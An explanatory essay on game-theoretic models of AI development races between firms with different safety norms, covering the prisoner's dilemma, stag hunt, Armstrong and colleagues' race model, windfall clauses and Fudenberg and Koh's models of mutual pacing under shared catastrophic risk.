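# AI development races between developers with different safety norms, and what restraint by a few leading firms can change

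## The question and the games used to study it

In an AI development race, several developers each try to be the first to build the most capable AI. A developer may be a company, a laboratory or a state programme. The frontier is the most advanced AI at a given time, and in late 2026 only a few firms work at it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Followers are developers that are behind these firms but can catch up, partly by learning from them. Some of the strongest followers are Chinese firms that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

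Developers racing to build AI accept different safety norms, or rules about how fast and how carefully they build it and for what uses. A developer with strict norms may spend months testing a model that a rival would release in weeks. The stricter developer shows restraint when it gives up speed, revenue or a use of AI for the sake of safety or ethics, though its rivals need not do so. Does such a race end with every developer adding to a danger they all share, and can a few leading firms change the outcome by holding back?

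Both questions became practical in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories, who numbered 1,386 according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), wrote that competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. On September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Three days later, Council on Foreign Relations fellow Connor Martin wrote in the council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

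### Three kinds of restraint

In public debate, "restraint" can mean at least three things. A developer can slow its capability work, for example by postponing a training run. It can spend more on safety, which covers testing, security and research on keeping models under control. Or it can refuse certain uses of its models, such as weapons or mass surveillance, and lose the contracts for them.

A firm can do any of these without the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished slower capability work from safety spending in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial share of its effort into studying and addressing risks, but that he had become convinced this was no longer enough. He argued that developers also had to limit capability growth to a pace that risk prevention could match, which is what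 "pacing" means in this debate.

Rivals respond differently to each kind of restraint. If a leader slows its capability work, followers narrow the gap and may pass it. Safety spending takes money, staff and computing power away from other work, but the firm may recover some of this through a more reliable product, and rivals can copy whatever it publishes. Refusing a surveillance contract has little direct effect on how fast frontier AI advances, but another developer may take the contract, and the surveillance would then go ahead anyway. Refusing the contract could therefore be futile even if developing a safety technique that every developer is free to adopt is not.

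### The tragedy of the commons

The feared outcome is usually called a tragedy of the commons, after the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 paper *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin described a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the full proceeds from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on every herdsman. Each herdsman does better by adding another animal, whatever the rest do, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin doubted that appeals to conscience could stop this and called for coercion that the users themselves had agreed to. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a round of testing gets the full benefit of the weeks it saves, but a serious accident would also harm its rivals and the public.

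Users of a commons can sometimes preserve it without an outside authority, though many readers took Hardin's account as proof that they never can. To test that belief, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and gathered comparable data on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how. Farmers managed 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. Rules varied widely, but the lasting systems tended to have clear boundaries between users and outsiders, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose with repeated violations.

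Ostrom also found conditions in which Hardin's prediction holds. In one set of laboratory experiments, eight subjects who could not communicate chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. Their combined earnings would have been highest if they had invested 36 tokens in total. The predicted total for self-interested players was 64, and the subjects invested even more. When other experiments allowed subjects to talk, overuse fell, even though no one enforced their promises.

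Frontier developers resemble Ostrom's fishers in some ways, since they are few, know one another and can talk. Monitoring is harder, however, because a rival may never learn that a developer cut short its safety tests, whereas fishers can see their neighbours' boats. Boundaries are also weak, because a follower with enough computing power can enter the race without permission.

### Two developers: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

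Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem more exact. In one game, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. Being fast is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that A gets more from it whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Both going fast is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone.

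This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for speed requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A does not need to distrust B, or even think about B. A promise from B to be careful does not help, because even if A believes it, A still gets 4 by choosing speed and only 3 by being careful.

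Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same numbers at one stage of their argument about states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They warn that only the order of the payoffs should matter, not the particular numbers. That order can change, because the 4 in the table assumes that a developer racing alone collects the prize and largely escapes the danger. If the danger also hits that developer, for instance because it loses control of its own system, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4.

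That one change makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If B is careful, A now does better by being careful (3) than by being fast (2). If B is fast, A still does better by being fast (1) than by being careful (0). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both fast. Both developers prefer the careful equilibrium, but one that is careful while the other is fast gets 0.

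In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from speed, so care is better only when p is above one half. If the payoff from racing alone rose from 2 to 2.5, p would have to exceed two thirds. If it rose to 3, A would be indifferent even if it were certain that B would be careful. Assurance about B can therefore make care the better choice, but A needs more of it as the payoff from racing alone approaches the payoff from shared care.

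Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive a stag hunt differently. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because reaching AGI first may not bring lasting dominance over rivals, and then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the gains from cooperation. Their argument depends on states coming to see the payoffs this way, and the two sides may see them differently.

This disagreement matters especially when developers have different safety norms. Suppose A believes the danger would hit it too and values racing alone at 2, while B dismisses the danger and values racing alone at 4. B goes fast whatever A does. A would be careful alongside a careful partner, but it can foresee B's choice, and against a fast rival it gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful, so both go fast. One developer's indifference to the danger is enough to cause the bad outcome, even though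 the other has no wish to exploit anyone.

A race can also present no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In a single round, mutual safety pays each player 1 and mutual unsafety pays each 2. In this ordering, which game theorists call Deadlock, each player prefers to develop unsafely, and both are better off when both do. The game also includes a risk, which builds up over the rounds, that a player who develops unsafely loses everything. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, the unsafe pair does worse, even though the unsafe move still pays more in every round. People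 who agree about the rewards of a race can therefore disagree about whether it is a dilemma because they estimate the risk differently.

### More than two developers

The same reasoning extends to any number of developers, N. Suppose each can cut corners on safety. A developer that does so gains g for itself and causes total harm d, which all N developers share equally. It therefore bears only d/N of the harm it causes. Economists call the rest, which falls on the other developers, an externality.

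A self-interested developer cuts corners when g is greater than d/N. If all of them do it, each collects g once but suffers a share of the harm from N separate acts, which adds up to d. All of them lose when g is less than d. The tragedy of the commons therefore occurs when

d/N < g < d.

Suppose each of five developers can gain 3 by cutting corners, which causes a harm of 10 split equally among all five. A developer that cuts corners bears only 2 of the harm it causes, so doing so raises its own payoff by 1, however many of the others do the same. The other four lose 2 each, so the externality is 8. If all five cut corners, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7, whereas each would end at 0 if all took care. A single developer that held back while the other four cut corners would end at −8.

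With three developers instead of five, each would bear a third of the harm it caused, about 3.3, which is more than the gain of 3 from cutting corners. When very few firms are racing, they may therefore have their own reason not to cut corners, provided that followers do not enter and that the firms themselves would suffer much of the harm. The developers do not weigh harm to the public, so a race that suits all of them can still be bad for everyone else.

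The formula assumes that harm accumulates evenly, with each careless developer adding the same amount, which may not be true of AI. Some dangers have thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers games in which a benefit appears only once enough players have contributed. A player whose contribution would reach that threshold decides the result for everyone and does better by contributing. If a single careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone's care is necessary. No developer can then skip precautions and still be kept safe by the others, so the game is closer to a stag hunt. In the encyclopedia's two-person example, taken from David Hume, two oarsmen sit on opposite sides of a boat and can cross only if both row.

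All of these games also assume that developers' choices affect the danger. Amodei (2026) defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the safeguards developers install, how carefully they train their models and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster. If care made no difference, d would be the same for careful and careless developers, and restraint would have a downside and no benefit.

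Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A second open question is what changes when only some of the players hold back. In the example with five developers, one firm's restraint lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its four rivals' combined payoff by 8, so restraint does some good even when nobody follows. Whether a firm would accept that loss, and whether rivals would use the benefit to race harder, depends on features of the race that the simple games leave out.

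## How the wish to be first lowers safety

In the games so far, each developer chose to be either careful or fast. A real developer also decides how careful to be, and it may give up more caution when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. It was published in a journal in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

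### A race between teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the safety levels the other teams picked.

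Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A firm that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has high enmity even if it does not hate its rivals.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution raises its score by only a tenth of the range of capability. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps them all.

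A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win. Winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth s × e (safety times enmity), so the incentive to cut safety grows with enmity. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the expected loss balance, unless the team already takes full precautions.

### Safety under three information conditions

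Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this close to the situation in AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth εse/μ, and costs it ε/n in added risk. Setting the two equal gives

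s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take the most risk in a race. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from skipping precautions. A strong team has less reason to skip them because it would probably win anyway.

In the third condition, every team knows every capability, and the result depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two payoffs are equal, so the leader chooses

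s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If they know neither team's capability, both choose full safety. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to the gap between them. The table gives the chance of disaster for a close race and for an uneven one.

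| Capabilities of the two teams | No information | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Making capabilities public therefore raises the chance of disaster in the close race, because the leader sees that it has little room for caution, and lowers it in the uneven race, because the leader sees that it has plenty. The chance of disaster, averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both are public. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by people knowing something true.

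### When the results weaken or reverse

The formulas give the following average chances of disaster as the race changes.

| Race | No information | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
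| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Adding teams usually raises the danger. When teams have no information about capabilities, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to narrow the gap between the top two. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

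The danger falls under all three conditions as μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, rises. With private knowledge it eventually falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because a disaster requires all n teams to be weak. With public knowledge it falls only in proportion to 1/μ, because a disaster requires only that the top two teams be close. Close races between well-informed rivals therefore remain dangerous for longest. Developers have little control over μ, which depends mainly on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions gains little speed.

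Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge, as in the last row of the table, where enmity and μ are both low. Halving enmity doubles the safety a leader can maintain for a given gap, but it raises the safety of a team that knows only its own capability by just a third.

Luck can also reverse the effect of public knowledge on safety. Armstrong and colleagues left luck out by assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the lower-scoring state some chance of winning. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. On their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and more than 99 per cent at 50. Races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness rises,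 because skipping a precaution then adds more to the chance of winning. They found public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighed the harm of discovering a narrow one.

The paper's example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they did not have, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Under the model, there would have been less reason to hurry if the real gap had been public. The example is better evidence about haste than about safety because it does not measure what precautions were skipped.

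### Sharing the winner's gains

If a large prize for coming first makes teams careless, sharing the prize should make them more careful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to share it, a windfall clause, in which AI firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

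The winner donates a share, τ, of its prize. Firms may value the donation less than profits of their own, and w measures the shortfall, from 0 (they value it just as much) to 1 (they consider it no better than a disaster). Winner and losers value the donated part equally, so they compete only over what remains. The effect is to shrink enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the close race above, with enmity (e) at 1 and public capabilities, the leader chose a safety level of 0.3. If firms pledge half the prize and w is 0.4, enmity falls to about 0.63 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.48. If they pledge the whole prize, enmity falls to zero and the leader takes full precautions.

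Firms might still refuse to sign away so much. Before they know their capabilities, each of the two firms in the example expects a payoff of only 0.29 from the race, since it wins half the time and 42 per cent of races end in disaster. If they pledge everything, each is certain to receive 1 − w, so signing is better for both if w is below about 0.71. At the milder enmity of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.4. Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because the clause then removes more danger.

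Developers may have reason to sign a clause pledging part of the prize even after their capabilities become known. With w still at 0.4, the leader in the close race could pledge about 80 per cent of the prize, take full precautions and raise its own payoff from 0.3 to 0.68. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause would only lose part of its prize by signing.

Bova and colleagues assume that the windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm could block it. They also acknowledge O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause also depends on the prize being something firms can divide. Donating profits would do little to calm a firm that mainly fears a rival's control over the technology.

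### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do not draw on a budget for safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and improves a firm's chance of reaching it first, but leaves less for safety, which raises the chance of catastrophe.

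In a model of the race, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raised the share devoted to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Speed lets any firm have AGI earlier, but a firm with rivals also gains by getting it before they do. Holding the pool fixed separates the effect of competition from that of the new money a new firm often brings.

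The model also has a critical number of firms, below which reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them. Above that number the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below that critical number. If it is, firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, and AGI is less likely to be catastrophic. With more firms, extra resources raise the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among a few developers more dangerous, even though it would make a race among many safer.

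### One prize, one move and a fixed cost of safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single large prize for finishing first. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer what a leader learns, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. In the model, if rivals soon share the prize, enmity is lower and safety is higher. But copying also narrows the gap between the top two developers, which lowers safety when capabilities are public. Because the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/e), copying that halved both would leave it unchanged.

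Because the model has a single prize, only the winner ever runs a dangerous system. In practice, developers that finish second also train and release powerful models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's precautions also affected the risk, safety fell. It can be as low as half its level in the original model if both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability. Caution still slows each state down, but it now controls only half of the risk.

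Teams in the model also move only once and at the same time, so none can wait to learn from the others. Actual developers release one system after another and can learn from what goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage to moving first leads firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from rivals' experiments, in which case too few enter the market.

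*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. A state that is behind waits to deploy until it has caught up if hostility is moderate or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and others, in which a wide gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A long lead may therefore be less reassuring than Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests, because a follower far behind a hostile rival may take desperate risks.

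The last assumption is that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. But safety also helps sales, because customers want products that work, as car buyers want air bags, and a firm with a reputation for accidents loses business. Suppose better sales offset half of this loss in score, so that a team's score was c − s/2. Doubling every score to 2c − s would not change who wins, so the race would be the same as one with μ = 4 instead of 2. In the two-team example with e = 1, the chance of disaster under public knowledge would fall from 42 to 23 per cent. If sales offset the whole loss, every team would take full precautions.

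The need to sell products gives developers more reason to make them reliable than to take precautions against catastrophe. Customers will notice if a coding assistant deletes files, but they cannot easily tell whether its developer skipped a test for a danger that has never yet occurred. A catastrophe would also mostly harm people who aren't customers.

### Whether competition makes the pace much too fast

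Matthew Barnett made a broader objection in a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nate Sharpe's post *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025) had described the race as a coordination problem, and Barnett replied that the race was not a tragedy of the commons. He compared it to a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction and stops where the risk outweighs the gain.

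Barnett gave three reasons why a developer's own calculation comes close to the planner's. Extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a polluting factory can. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach far beyond the winning firm. And the firms hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. In his view, developers move at different speeds because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits.

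Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that a developer that expects a rival to impose some risk on the world anyway counts only the risk it would add. The next developer then takes the slightly higher risk as given and adds its own. The reward for adding risk can be large, because a firm whose models are months behind may lose money on each sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with AGI. Shulman noted that Elon Musk's distrust of Google's leadership was a significant part of why OpenAI was founded.

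Suppose two developers are equally likely to win a race, and each would cause a disaster with probability 20 per cent if it won. Both know that a disaster would kill them both. Each values its own safe success at 1, the other's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, so each expects a payoff of 0.6. If one developer accepts a 25 per cent risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent, its expected payoff rises to 0.61. If the other does the same, their chances are even again, the overall risk of disaster is 25 per cent, and each expects about 0.56.

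Other models reach similar conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not affect when players deploy AGI, because it appears in all their payoffs. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players can develop a technology recklessly even though they fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. The shared risk of extinction that Barnett points to is therefore not enough to align private and social interests.

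His point about shared benefits is stronger, because it is a claim that enmity is low. Barnett accepted in a later reply that competition speeds up AI and may lead developers to take more risk, but he doubted that the effect was large. He considered Musk unusual and thought most technology executives wanted ordinary profits, not dominance. He added that some political incentives favour developing AI too slowly, since politicians can take credit for restrictions whose downsides everyone shares.

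In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ = 2 and public capabilities, an enmity of only 0.1 still produces a 5 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 12 per cent with five. A team with no rivals would choose full safety and face no risk. But the model understates the reasons to hurry, because a lone team loses nothing by going slowly. In Jones's framework, delay means lost growth and later medical advances. Armstrong's model can show that rivalry adds risk, but not that the present pace is too fast once those losses are counted.

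According to Choi and colleagues, competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, even when the same firms would choose the socially best time if they maximised their joint profit.

Barnett proposed a test of his own view. If developers wanted a slower pace and felt trapped, they would lobby for limits on everyone, and as far as he knew in May 2025, they were not. The four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, which counts against his view, though endorsing a slowdown is easier than supporting a law that enforces one. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because they ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. On the other hand, Amodei came to favour limits after changing his mind about whether safety work was enough, as Barnett's explanation would predict.

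## When rivals can observe each other and respond

Real developers watch one another's releases and can speed up or slow down in response. If one developer slows down, a rival might slow down in return, which cannot happen in Armstrong and colleagues' one-move race.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

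### Two firms with adjustable speeds

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. Once a firm reaches the threshold, it can pace, which means moving at speed g to stay at the threshold.

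A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its hazard, the rate per unit of time at which it occurs given that it has not occurred yet, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

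Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α (alpha) measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β (beta) how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, advancing by 0.1 raises a firm's profit by 22 per cent, and the same advance by its rival cuts that profit by about 10 per cent. Development is free in the model, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

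Because the danger may grow as a race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the real, changing hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

### Three regions

Suppose both firms are level with the threshold. Their profits grow at the rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing therefore costs each firm the difference in growth but spares it the hazard, so both are better off pacing when the effective hazard is above

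(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. When both slow down, each recovers part of that loss because its rival is also advancing more slowly. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the effective hazard is above

(1 − g)α,

and then only for the firm in front, because a follower's pause does not lower the frontier.

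Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Threats cannot change this, because a firm that races forever gets at least the payoff from mutual racing, whatever its rival does. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because the leading firm would gain by keeping to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, not on the firms' past behavior.

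With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows the present value of each firm's future profits at three hazard levels, if the firm initially earns 1 per unit of time and discounts the future at a rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either racing or pacing |
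| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

Greater danger therefore favours restraint. Faster progress on safety also favours it, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Patient firms are also more willing to pace when the hazard rises during a race, because they give more weight to later dangers. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to the public.

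Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not be able to reach it from where they start. Two tied firms that are slightly above the threshold pause and wait for safety to catch up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger for a long time. A slowdown is harder to sustain once capabilities are far ahead of safety.

### What a leader gains or loses by slowing down

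When racing and pacing can both last, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm starts on the threshold with its rival 0.1 behind. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat over that period because its gain from its own progress exactly offsets its loss from the rival's.

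If the rival is committed to racing, it keeps racing after it catches up, and the leader has to start racing too. Slowing down then gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader therefore races, although slowing down would have reduced its payoff by only 1.5 per cent.

The same slowdown is worth about 0.370 if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, which is 7 per cent more than racing. On these figures, a leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival will do the same after catching up. The leader loses little by trying, because it can see whether the rival has slowed and can resume racing immediately if it has not.

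A large lead makes slowing down less attractive in this example. The rival races until it is level, so the leader must give up its whole lead before both firms pace. A leader more than about 0.29 ahead would do better to race than to slow down immediately, even if it were certain its rival would pace after catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large lead made the leader safer.

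### The threat to resume racing

Firms can also base their choices on what their rivals have done. For example, each firm might pace until one of them races, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each does at least as well if both pace as if both race.

The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that is racing, so a firm loses nothing by carrying it out. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms know that breaking the arrangement would replace a future worth 0.400 with one worth about 0.345, so neither has reason to break it, even without a contract or regulator.

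But cooperation between profit-seeking firms can be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh describe cases in which firms that place enough weight on future profits can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

The threat to resume racing works only if each firm finds out quickly that the other has sped up. But developers can run AI systems internally that their rivals have not seen. In an extension of the model, a new system becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed lag, L. A firm can then race in secret for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the lead is permanent.

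Pacing cannot last if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and it can last with any lag if the hazard is above the higher cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag. The table gives this maximum for the example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
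|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of these figures matter. They show that openness matters most when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, the gain from mutual pacing is so small that even a short secret sprint is worth more.

A firm can therefore benefit from revealing its own unreleased work, because its rival then has less reason to fear that it is secretly racing ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing outside evaluators in the firms, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The paper's model does not address whether evaluators could see enough in practice to verify a slowdown.

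### When stopping is permanent

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studied two firms that each advance at full speed until they choose to stop, and cannot restart afterward. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier does not pass the level of capability at which a firm would rather stop than go on alone. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Competition may still push the frontier well past the point where a firm with no serious rival would stop.

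Delayed news makes stopping riskier, because the rival keeps advancing until it learns of the stop. In one example, the hazard during a race is 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster comes. The limit is this high because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much to each firm as racing forever, so even a small chance that the rival will find out in time makes stopping worthwhile.

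When firms learn what their rivals are doing faster than this, each still prefers to stop second, because it can gain on a rival that has already stopped. Each therefore waits for the other to stop, and together they push the frontier too far, though the overshoot shrinks as they learn of each other's actions sooner.

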